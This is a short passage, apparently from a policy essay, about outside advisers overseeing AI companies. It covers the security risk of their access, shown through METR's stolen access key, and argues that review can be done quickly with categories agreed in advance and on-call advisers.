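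Outside access also creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May they tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Advisers can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, as the METR team does, and they rarely need a copy of the model. The remaining risk is a reason to keep the number of advisers small and to choose people who will accept strict rules about documents.

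A company whose research moves twice as fast may object that it cannot wait weeks for a panel to meet. This is a good argument against reviewing each use separately, but not against agreeing on categories of use beforehand. In urgent cases, one or two on-call advisers could answer within a day or two, while the company kept the use small and easy to reverse. Developers have also shown they can wait when they think it necessary. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026.
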